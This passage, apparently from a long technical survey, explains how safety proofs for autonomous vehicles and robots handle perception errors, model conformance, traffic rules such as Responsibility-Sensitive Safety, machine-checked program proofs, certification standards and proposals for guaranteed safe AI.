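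The proof assumes that every error stays within the bounds, but it allows for any sequence of errors within them, including the worst. A few larger errors would probably do no harm, but a steady error within the bounds could push the aircraft sideways for the full 20 seconds. Random simulation tends to miss this danger because independent errors largely cancel out. In a second example, a rover navigating around obstacles, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state on their grid and still missed many of the unsafe states.

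Real perception errors can persist, because a network may misread the same scene in one image after another. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a case from the taxiing task in which the network mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with an artificial patch in the images, the aircraft completed its route.

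### Modelling the camera

Some researchers keep the images in the analysis and model how the camera forms them. In a *pinhole camera* model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance of fX/Z from the image centre, where f is the focal length. If the scene consists of triangles, as in computer graphics, this formula determines the whole image.

An image has finitely many pixels, so whole regions of camera positions produce exactly the same image. A verifier can split the set of positions into these regions and run the network once for each, much as Bak and Tran did with rounded states for ACAS Xu. Mitra and colleagues report that this took about an hour for road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. Later work scales better by grouping similar images. But real streets contain far more detail, and the model must also describe light and weather.

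The alternative is to learn the camera model. A *generative network* trained on real or simulated images takes the state and a few numbers that represent other variation, and produces a plausible image. Connecting it to the perception and control networks creates one large network with only a handful of inputs, which existing tools can analyse. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. Researchers can measure how many of their recorded images the generator comes close to reproducing, but they can't measure this for future images.

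### Turning errors into probabilities

A third approach estimates how often each error occurs instead of giving worst-case bounds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies it to TaxiNet, a taxiing network developed by Boeing. The analysis divides the aircraft's sideways position into five classes and tallies the network's classifications of 11,108 images. When the aircraft was in the outermost class on one side, the network classified 25 per cent of the images correctly and placed the aircraft in the centre class in 38 per cent.

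These shares become transition probabilities. At each step the model draws an estimate at random, with probabilities that depend on the true class, then applies the controller's response and moves the aircraft. A *probabilistic model checker* then calculates the exact probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway in this model.

The calculation treats the errors at successive steps as independent once the state is known. If the network places an outermost aircraft in the centre 38 per cent of the time, this assumption gives five such errors in a row a probability of 0.8 per cent. But if a shadow that stays in view causes the errors, the probability of five in a row could be close to 38 per cent.

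*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) removes part of this problem by building separate error models for bright and dark images. A single pooled model behaves as if the light changed at random from one step to the next. The separate models still average over any causes of error that have not been separated out.

### Error bounds that differ between regions

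The two-step method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines measured perception errors with worst-case reachability analysis. Perception errors often depend strongly on the state. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed, and a laser scanner has more trouble near a corner. A single error bound for all states would therefore make the controller's input look unreliable everywhere.

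The first step divides the state space into box-shaped regions and uses conformal prediction to find a bound for each region:

1. Record runs of the complete system, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. For each region, take the largest error that each run produced while it was there.
3. Give region i an allowed error rate αᵢ, so that all the rates add up to α.
4. Rank the errors from the N runs that visited the region, and use the one with rank (N + 1)(1 − αᵢ), rounded up, as the bound ηᵢ.

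Each score is the largest error over a whole visit, so the probability that a new run's error ever exceeds the bound in region i is at most αᵢ. The probability that it exceeds the bound in any region is at most the sum of the αᵢ, which is α.

More regions allow the bounds to follow the errors more closely, but each region receives a smaller share of α. With 1,500 runs and α = 5 per cent, a single region would use the 1,426th smallest error as its bound. If seven regions share α equally and every run visits all of them, each uses the 1,491st. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, therefore uses a separate set of runs to search for good region boundaries. It gives more weight to small bounds in regions that the system visits often or early, because early errors have more time to grow.

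The second step is reachability analysis, which allows the controller's input to differ from the true value by up to ηᵢ in either direction while the set of states is in region i. The program treats the regions as modes of a hybrid system and propagates Taylor models through them. As at other mode switches, it splits sets that straddle a boundary and merges similar ones to limit their number.

With probability at least 1 − α, a new run stays inside the computed sets at every step. This probability covers the random starting state, the perception errors and the choice of calibration runs. If the sets contain no unsafe state and α is 5 per cent, a new run is safe with probability at least 95 per cent, and the analysis gives no guarantee for the remaining 5 per cent. Raising the probability to 99.9 per cent, with α divided into seven equal shares, would require at least 6,999 calibration runs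 for each region. With exactly 6,999, the error bound for a region would be the largest error observed in its runs.

Giving each region of the state space its own error bound can make the reachable sets much smaller than a single bound does. The preliminary version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), used the benchmark Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from images, while the controller receives the exact velocity. With a single bound, the widest reachable set spanned 0.939 units of a 1.8-unit track. Seven regions of equal size reduced this to 0.203, and seven optimised regions to 0.115.

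Geng and colleagues compared the later version, whose bound varies between regions, with a stronger alternative whose bound varies over time. On Mountain Car, the widths of the sets over all 90 steps totalled 4.36 with the region-based bounds, 21 per cent less than the 5.51 with the best time-based bounds. The region-based computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based one.

For a model racing car with a laser scanner, the total area fell only from 2.469 to 2.456 m², although the proven distance from the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. All the cars start close together and use the same throttle, so they reach the difficult corner at about the same time. This probably explains why bounds that vary over time work almost as well there.

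### Including the estimate in the game

Fixed error bounds don't capture how a robot's uncertainty depends on where it goes. A robot that drives away from a radio beacon, for instance, gradually loses track of its position. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* therefore defines the Hamilton-Jacobi game on the information available to the controller. The game's state consists of the exactly known variables, the estimates of the others, and the *covariance*, a matrix that describes how large the estimation errors are likely to be.

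A Kalman filter, or a similar estimator, updates the estimates and the covariance. It predicts each measurement and shifts the estimate in proportion to the *innovation*, the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction. Future innovations are unknown, so the opponent chooses them, up to a limit of κ standard deviations. The game also enlarges the obstacle:

margin = g(estimate) − κσ

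where g measures the distance to the obstacle and σ is the standard deviation of the position error in its most uncertain direction. If the value is positive and κ = 3, the true position in two dimensions is outside the obstacle with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent. With κ = 2, the figure is 86.5 per cent. This guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole run can be higher.

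The additional variables bring the pursuit game Air3D from three dimensions to six, so a neural network has to compute the value function. On a part of the problem that a grid solver could check, the network labelled 4 to 9 per cent of the unsafe states as safe.

Simulations compared the resulting safety filter with several others. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3 and, for the pursuit game, a medium initial uncertainty. There were 7,500 runs per filter in the pursuit game and 2,000 in each of the other tests.

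| Filter | Pursuit game | Quadrotor | Car leaving a beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Treats the estimate as exact | 26.9 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Fixed margin for the usual uncertainty | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier function using the covariance | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Estimation-aware | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

For the quadrotor and the car, a large enough fixed margin was as safe as the estimation-aware filter but more intrusive. It acted in 49 per cent of the car's time steps, compared with 29 per cent for the filter. In the pursuit game, neither fixed margin was enough, because corrections to the estimate could push the estimate into the enlarged obstacle even under the best control. The estimation-aware filter allowed for these corrections, but it intervened in 99 per cent of the runs.

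None of these tests used a camera or a perception network. The guarantee assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the covariance describes them correctly. A network that mistakes a marking for the centreline and reports a small uncertainty violates both assumptions.

### When new conditions differ from the recorded ones

Contracts, generators, error probabilities and conformal bounds come from recorded data and can fail when conditions change. Suppose engineers measured the car's 5 per cent error in clear weather, and in fog the network overestimates the gap by 20 per cent. The car starts braking at an estimated 26.25 m, but the true gap is 21.9 m, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The reachability proof contains no mistake, but its assumption of a 5 per cent error no longer holds.

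The calibration data must resemble the conditions of use, but the network's training data need not. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in their experiments. The errors grew, but the bounds remained valid because the calibration runs contained the same blur.

Calibration data can stop being representative when the weather, the controller or the perception network changes. A new controller takes the vehicle through different states, and a retrained network makes different errors. Waite and colleagues therefore require calibration runs with the same controller that will be used later. They leave other controllers and the step from simulation to reality to future work. Mitra and colleagues conclude that guarantees from such data hold only while the system stays within a narrow range of operating conditions.

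One response is to monitor those conditions. Li and colleagues' contract includes a list of safe combinations of ambient light and sun angle, which an aircraft could check before an approach. Mitra and colleagues describe monitors that learn to predict from measurable quantities whether a vehicle is about to leave its permitted conditions. Such a monitor can make mistakes, and it covers only the factors that somebody thought to include. For example, checking the lighting conditions would not have revealed the misleading runway marking.

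Other monitors examine the network's behaviour on each image. The run-time check for TaxiNet rejected 18 per cent of the images. Among the remaining images from the outermost class, the network was right 30 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent without the check, so most of the errors in that class passed the check. Rejecting an estimate helps only if the vehicle can still reach safety without it. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away, but a car that loses its view in fast traffic has fewer options.

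The bounds can also allow for changes in conditions. Suppose up to 3 per cent of future runs take place in conditions that the data do not represent, and that the bounds fail in all of them. To keep an overall guarantee of 95 per cent, the bounds must hold in 98 per cent of the familiar runs, so the engineer uses a higher rank and obtains larger reachable sets. If 5 per cent of runs were unfamiliar, the bounds would have to hold in every familiar run, which no finite sample can guarantee. More refined methods assume a limit on the distance between the old and new distributions, as in the extension of scenario optimisation mentioned earlier. The user still has to choose that limit, and cannot work out from data collected on clear days how much conditions will differ in fog.

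## From a proof about a model to a claim about a machine

A correct safety proof can fail to apply to a machine in fog, because fog breaks an assumption about perception. Every safety proof depends on several assumptions like this, and the proof does not establish that they are true.

| What the proof takes as given | How it can be wrong | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of motion | The braking car's equations leave out its tyres, so they cannot predict a skid | Compare predictions with recorded runs |
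| The bounds on disturbances, including perception errors | The road is more slippery than the bounds allow | Measure disturbances in recorded runs and monitor them in operation |
| The safety requirement | It permits something that most people would call an accident | Look for permitted runs that nobody would accept |
| The behaviour of other people | A driver changes lane more abruptly than the model allows | Compare the model with traffic recordings and traffic law |
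| The code and hardware | The program contains a bug, or a brake line bursts | Prove properties of the program, test the parts and add backups |

### Widening a model until it contains the recorded runs

*Conformance checking* tests the equations and the disturbance bounds together. A model is *reachset-conformant* to a machine if its reachable set contains everything the machine can do at each moment, given the same starting state and commands. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the machine.

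Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how to construct such a model from recorded data:

1. Build an ordinary model that predicts a single run.
2. Add uncertain quantities wherever the model may be wrong, such as an error in the deceleration or in a sensor reading.
3. Find the smallest bounds on these quantities for which every recorded run lies inside the reachable sets.

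The ordinary model of the braking car predicts a stopping distance of 25 m from 20 m/s. Suppose five test stops take 24.6, 24.9, 25.4, 25.8 and 26.1 m. The longest corresponds to a deceleration of 7.66 m/s² instead of 8, so the model needs an uncertainty of ±0.34 m/s². It then predicts stopping distances from 24.0 to 26.1 m, which include all five. If a sixth stop takes 27 m, the uncertainty has to grow to ±0.59 m/s², and any proof that used the old bound needs repeating.

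Lützow and colleagues applied the method to a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight braking runs with the brake hot or cold, dry, wet or corroded. When they fitted a single ordinary model to six of the runs, its mean squared error in predicting brake pressure was 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to individual runs. They then added uncertainty bounds to the single model, and its reachable sets contained all six runs and the two they had held back.

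They also doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a late software update might. The pressure then rose faster, and for part of a new run it lay outside the old reachable sets. For the sets to contain this run, they had to raise the bound on one pressure parameter from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. Without data from such a run, engineers can only widen the bounds by judgement, and Lützow and colleagues stress that no statistical guarantee applies until new data arrive.

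Engineers can test the parts of a large machine separately instead of running one large experiment. Lützow and colleagues proved that connecting conformant models of the parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant model of the whole. They combined a neural-network model of the brake's hydraulics with a separate model of its friction. The combined model's sets contained the recorded torques but were wider than those of the model fitted to the whole brake.

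The method also works for systems that switch between modes. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, used it for two robots that make and break contact with objects. They added uncertainty to the moments of contact as well as to the motion.

Engineers who calibrate the bounds with one reachability program and then verify with a more precise one may get smaller sets that no longer contain the recorded runs. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires the verification program to be either the same one or a more conservative one.

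Some requirements need a stricter kind of conformance, in which the model can reproduce each recorded run as a whole. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, give the example of a pendulum at rest that receives one small push to the left or right. Its position at each of the next two steps may be −a or a, but it is always the same at both steps. Sets that list the possible positions at each step separately also allow a jump from a to −a. That does no harm when the requirement is to stay out of an unsafe region, but it matters when the requirement concerns how the position changes over time.

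### Why conformance is again a sampling argument

A reachability proof covers every disturbance within the bounds, but the bounds come from finitely many runs. In the car example, the sixth stop is as likely as any of the first five to be the one that needs the widest bound. The chance that it falls outside the model is therefore at most 1 in 6. In general, if the engineers fit p bounds to n runs, the model contains a new run with an average probability of at least

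1 − p/(n + 1)

The brake model has six bounds and was fitted to six runs, so the formula guarantees only 14 per cent. Even this figure holds only if the underlying ordinary model came from other data, but Lützow and colleagues fitted it to the same six runs. A 95 per cent guarantee would take 119 runs, or 419 for the combined hydraulics and friction model, which has 21 bounds. Lützow and colleagues present the eight runs as a demonstration and say that a useful guarantee would take considerably more.

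This formula gives an average over possible samples. The scenario formula from the discussion of sampled reachable sets can give a guarantee about one particular model. In the pendulum study, a model with five adjustable numbers, based on 500 recorded runs, contains at least 95 per cent of new runs, and the chance that this claim is wrong is less than one in a million. Raising the share to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. Fewer adjustable numbers give a stronger guarantee but a cruder model. For an industrial robot with 12 state variables, a separate bound for every source of error would have required at least 24 numbers, so Lützow and colleagues tied several together and used 7 or 13.

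The runs must also come from the conditions in which the machine will work. All eight brake tests used the same sequence of commanded pressures, so they support no statistical claim about a driver who pumps the pedal. Rare conditions are a problem even with varied data. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of monitoring at sea, checked whether the disturbances in 60 trials in waves stayed within the range that the reachability analysis had assumed. In two trials they did not. With 95 per cent confidence, the true share of such trials could be as high as about 10 per cent. A disturbance outside the range does not necessarily push the vessel outside its reachable set, but the proof no longer covers that trial.

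The proof's guarantee ends up being statistical, and engineers could also get a statistical guarantee by counting collisions directly, since 299 runs without a collision would bound the collision rate at 1 per cent. The advantage of the model is that they can record braking on an empty track and then analyse thousands of situations with obstacles, including some too dangerous to stage. This step relies on physics as well as statistics, because it assumes that the brakes behave the same way whether or not there is an obstacle ahead.

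### A requirement that is too weak

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, found that participants did not share a single definition of safety. Some meant that a system stays in a safe set of states, others that it withstands attacks, and others that the people around it can understand what it will do. Even a requirement that everyone accepts can lose part of its meaning when it is written as a formula.

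In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a stop function for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The informal requirement was that the robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles. In the formal version, the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They proved that the stop function obeys this rule and tested the complete robot in simulation and in a laboratory.

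But a robot travelling at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop, so it could send the stop command exactly as required and still hit the obstacle. With the same braking, 5 cm is enough only at speeds below about 0.45 m/s. The rule also applies only to obstacles the robot detects, and Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the processing of sensor data or the software that carries messages between the robot's components.

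### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Requirements are hardest to write for road traffic. If a proof has to allow for everything another driver could physically do, almost no road can be proved safe, because an oncoming car can always swerve across the centre line too late for anyone to react. Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviour the model should exclude.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed an answer in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, turns common ideas about careful driving into formulas. A car following another must keep a gap of at least

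d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking one can reasonably expect. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b_r or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

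If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero and the rule becomes the one Platzer proved for the car approaching a stoplight. At 20 m/s, with half a second to respond and a = 2 m/s², that rule gave 37.8 m. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 12.8 m. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s², the gap rises to 40.4 m.

Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with a limited view. When a gap becomes too small, the car must make a *proper response*, which in this case means braking until the gap is large enough again. If all road users follow the rules and the assumed limits are right, no collisions occur. The proof is by induction, like the one for the Simplex supervisor.

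But other road users break rules. Suppose a driver cuts in 8 m ahead of the automated car, at the same speed of 20 m/s, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The automated car reacts after half a second and brakes just as hard. It still hits the other car 2.25 seconds after the braking began, at a speed difference of 4 m/s. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible, and the automated car has done everything the theorem requires. A car can therefore be proved never to cause a collision and still be in many, and its passengers may be hurt whoever is to blame. RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision it did not cause if it can do so without causing another, but no theorem guarantees that it always can.

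The assumed limits matter as much as the rules. The 12.8 m gap assumes that the car in front needs 25 m to stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the car behind needs 37.8 m. Always keeping that distance would be safer in this respect, but other drivers would keep moving into the gap. RSS doesn't set these limits, and neither does IEEE 2846 (2022), a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider.

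UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, does fix some numbers. When a slower vehicle cuts in after a visible sideways movement, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the speed difference in metres per second. This is the time needed for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². At a difference of 12 m/s it comes to 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 m. The regulation thus draws a line between collisions that the car must prevent and those it may be unable to prevent.

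A proof of RSS compliance establishes how the automated car behaves. The remaining harm depends on how often other people break the rules, which only traffic data can show. Crash rates for driverless taxis include all collisions, even those caused by other people, which the theorem does not rule out.

### Proofs about the program itself

Even if the model and requirement are right, the program running in the car may not match the controller in the proof. Proofs about real programs have advanced, however. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the proofs.

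The project began with *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test is a small program that passes data to a library, and a tool runs it on many random inputs to look for crashes. Claude had to prove that the same program does not crash on any input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such programs and all inputs under 64 MB. They show that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof differs from the fuzz test in the same way that computing a car's reachable set differs from simulating the car.

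The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*). No person will read them, but the proof checker Rocq examines every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

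These proofs cover programs for RISC-V processors and rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. They establish only that the programs do not crash. A braking program can run without memory errors and still brake too late, for example if it calculates with b = 10 m/s² when the brakes deliver only 8 m/s².

Verifying compiled code removes the need to assume that the compiler translated the source code into machine instructions correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for verifying x86 programs in the same way. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common.

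### A machine-checked tilt estimator

A proof checker can also check the mathematics behind a controller. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a method for estimating a humanoid robot's *tilt*, the direction of gravity relative to its body. A robot with a wrong estimate may not detect that it is falling. Walking makes tilt difficult to estimate because an accelerometer measures the robot's acceleration together with gravity, so the method also uses the robot's speed and rate of rotation.

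Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq to check the derivation, by the method's inventors, of a differential equation for the error of the estimate. They had to build up the necessary theory, including the theorem that a differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state if its right-hand side does not change too abruptly. Nagumo's condition for invariant sets also depends on this uniqueness.

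They then proved that an estimate of unit length keeps that length. They also proved that its error always settles either at zero or at a value where the estimate points exactly the wrong way, as if the robot were upside down. The inventors' full theorem is that almost every starting error shrinks to zero, but the machine-checked part does not yet rule out the upside-down estimate.

The equation also assumes exact measurements. Affeldt and colleagues note that a correct estimate depends on the mathematics, the program and the calibration of the sensors. Their proof concerns the mathematics. Other researchers are doing similar work in Lean, another proof checker, and *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies Lean to system identification, the fitting of models to measured data.

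### What cheaper proofs change

Language models suit this work because a mistake in a proof does little damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model can try again. For autonomous systems, this automation would help most with work that experts now do by hand, such as finding the invariants for a proof in KeYmaera X. Engineers could also produce a proof after every software update instead of once per product.

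Other parts of the work do not get easier. A grid in six dimensions still has 10¹² points, and someone still has to measure how well wet brakes work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the robot with the 5 cm rule supports their point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but adds that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified, and that such systems can still have bugs.

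A program that writes the assumptions as well as the proof may also write assumptions that contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Suppose a model of the car requires the speed to be above 20 m/s in one line and below 10 m/s in another. No state satisfies both, so the model contains no state in which the car crashes, and a proof checker will accept the claim that it never does. Engineers can guard against this by asking for at least one realistic run that meets all the assumptions.

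### How aviation and vehicle rules treat proofs

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has a formal methods supplement, DO-333 (2011), that lets a manufacturer replace some reviews and tests with proofs if the method is sound and the manufacturer justifies every assumption. The manufacturer must still test the software on the actual flight computer, because a proof about the code does not show that the code and the hardware work together.

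The rules for cars are looser. ISO 26262, the standard for failures in a car's electronics and software, grades components by the harm a failure could cause. For the two highest of its four grades, it recommends formal verification of software units but recommends inspection more strongly. ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing has failed, for example because a camera misreads a scene. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe enough. A reachability proof can be part of that evidence, alongside tests and data from operation.

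Under these standards, a proof can support a claim about a component or a function, but a proof alone is not enough to make the case for the whole vehicle. *Science of Safe AI* calls for new forms of certification for systems in which learned perception and control are closely connected, such as an autopilot that steers by camera. Safety standards for humanoid robots are still being prepared, and Affeldt and colleagues expect them to include formal proofs, as the Common Criteria for IT security already do.

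### Worst-case proof or a provable failure rate

Researchers disagree about which kind of guarantee to aim for. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want to give up the goal of proving that a complex robot or car is safe in every scenario. In their view, such proofs take too much computation and are too conservative, and nobody has managed one for a car in real traffic. They do not trust testing in simulation either, because it can badly underestimate the risk. They propose a proof that the failure rate is below a chosen limit:

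E[f(x)] < θ

Here x is a scenario drawn at random from real operation, f(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and θ is the limit on the failure rate. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. Developers would start with a limit they can prove the system meets and lower it as the system improves. The approach would keep some worst-case analysis by assuming the worst reasonable behaviour from people who react to the system.

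No sound method can prove that the car whose brakes respond late is safe, even though it collides in only 2 per cent of runs. To get a worst-case proof, its designer would have to forbid it to drive at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from an obstacle. Accepting a small failure rate is attractive because the designer can then compare that risk with others.

Defenders of worst-case proof can answer that they need only the limits of each disturbance, whereas He and colleagues need to know how often each combination of disturbances occurs to establish a failure rate. In the same example, the collision rate rose almost fivefold when late braking and weak braking coincided. If the probabilities come from a simulator, a proof must also bound the difference between the simulator and the world, which is the weakness that He and colleagues see in ordinary testing. Without such knowledge, showing by testing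 that failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft.

Averages can also hide failures that occur together. The workshop report notes that a whole fleet making the same unsafe decision does more harm than one bad driver. A fault that affects a car once in a million trips may look acceptable, but if it depends on the date or on a software update, every car in the fleet could fail on the same morning. An attacker can also seek out the rare case.

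Proof and testing depend on each other. The disturbance bounds in a worst-case proof come from samples, as in the brake tests, and testing can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion without some structure that a proof can exploit. A practical compromise is to prove that the machine is safe as long as disturbances stay within certain bounds, then estimate how often they do. This works well for brakes and gusts of wind, which engineers can measure thousands of times, but less well for other people's behaviour, which can change once automated cars are common.

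### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from vehicles to advanced AI in general. In its framework, a *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For the braking car, these would be the equations of motion, the condition s ≥ 0 and the reachability program. The framework allows for different strengths of guarantee, including an upper limit on the probability of harm.

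In the LessWrong forum essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees only about systems of symbols with complete rules, such as programs. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body or a city precisely enough to apply them. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon, and points out that a guarantee about a physical device lasts only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the device.

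As a partial answer, the framework allows a world model to be conservative instead of exact, just as a model of a car can replace the details of its tyres with a bound on the braking force. It also explicitly states its guarantees relative to the world model, which people can inspect and criticise. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) adds that engineers can design new systems, especially secure hardware, to be simple enough for proofs, and need not verify the world as they find it.

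Cautious models work well for vehicle brakes, where a few quantities matter and engineers can repeat an experiment under the same conditions. But for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, engineers do not know which quantities matter and have no comparable runs from which to estimate a bound. A bound wide enough to be safe might then rule out every useful action.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven in this respect. Claude's 180 million lines concern software, whose rules are fully known, and show that proofs on that scale are now practical. Dickson's main objection concerns the world model, and the brake tests show how much measurement even a single brake requires. The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in a well-understood physical setting, such as controlling a power grid, and for the software and hardware that restrict what an AI can do.
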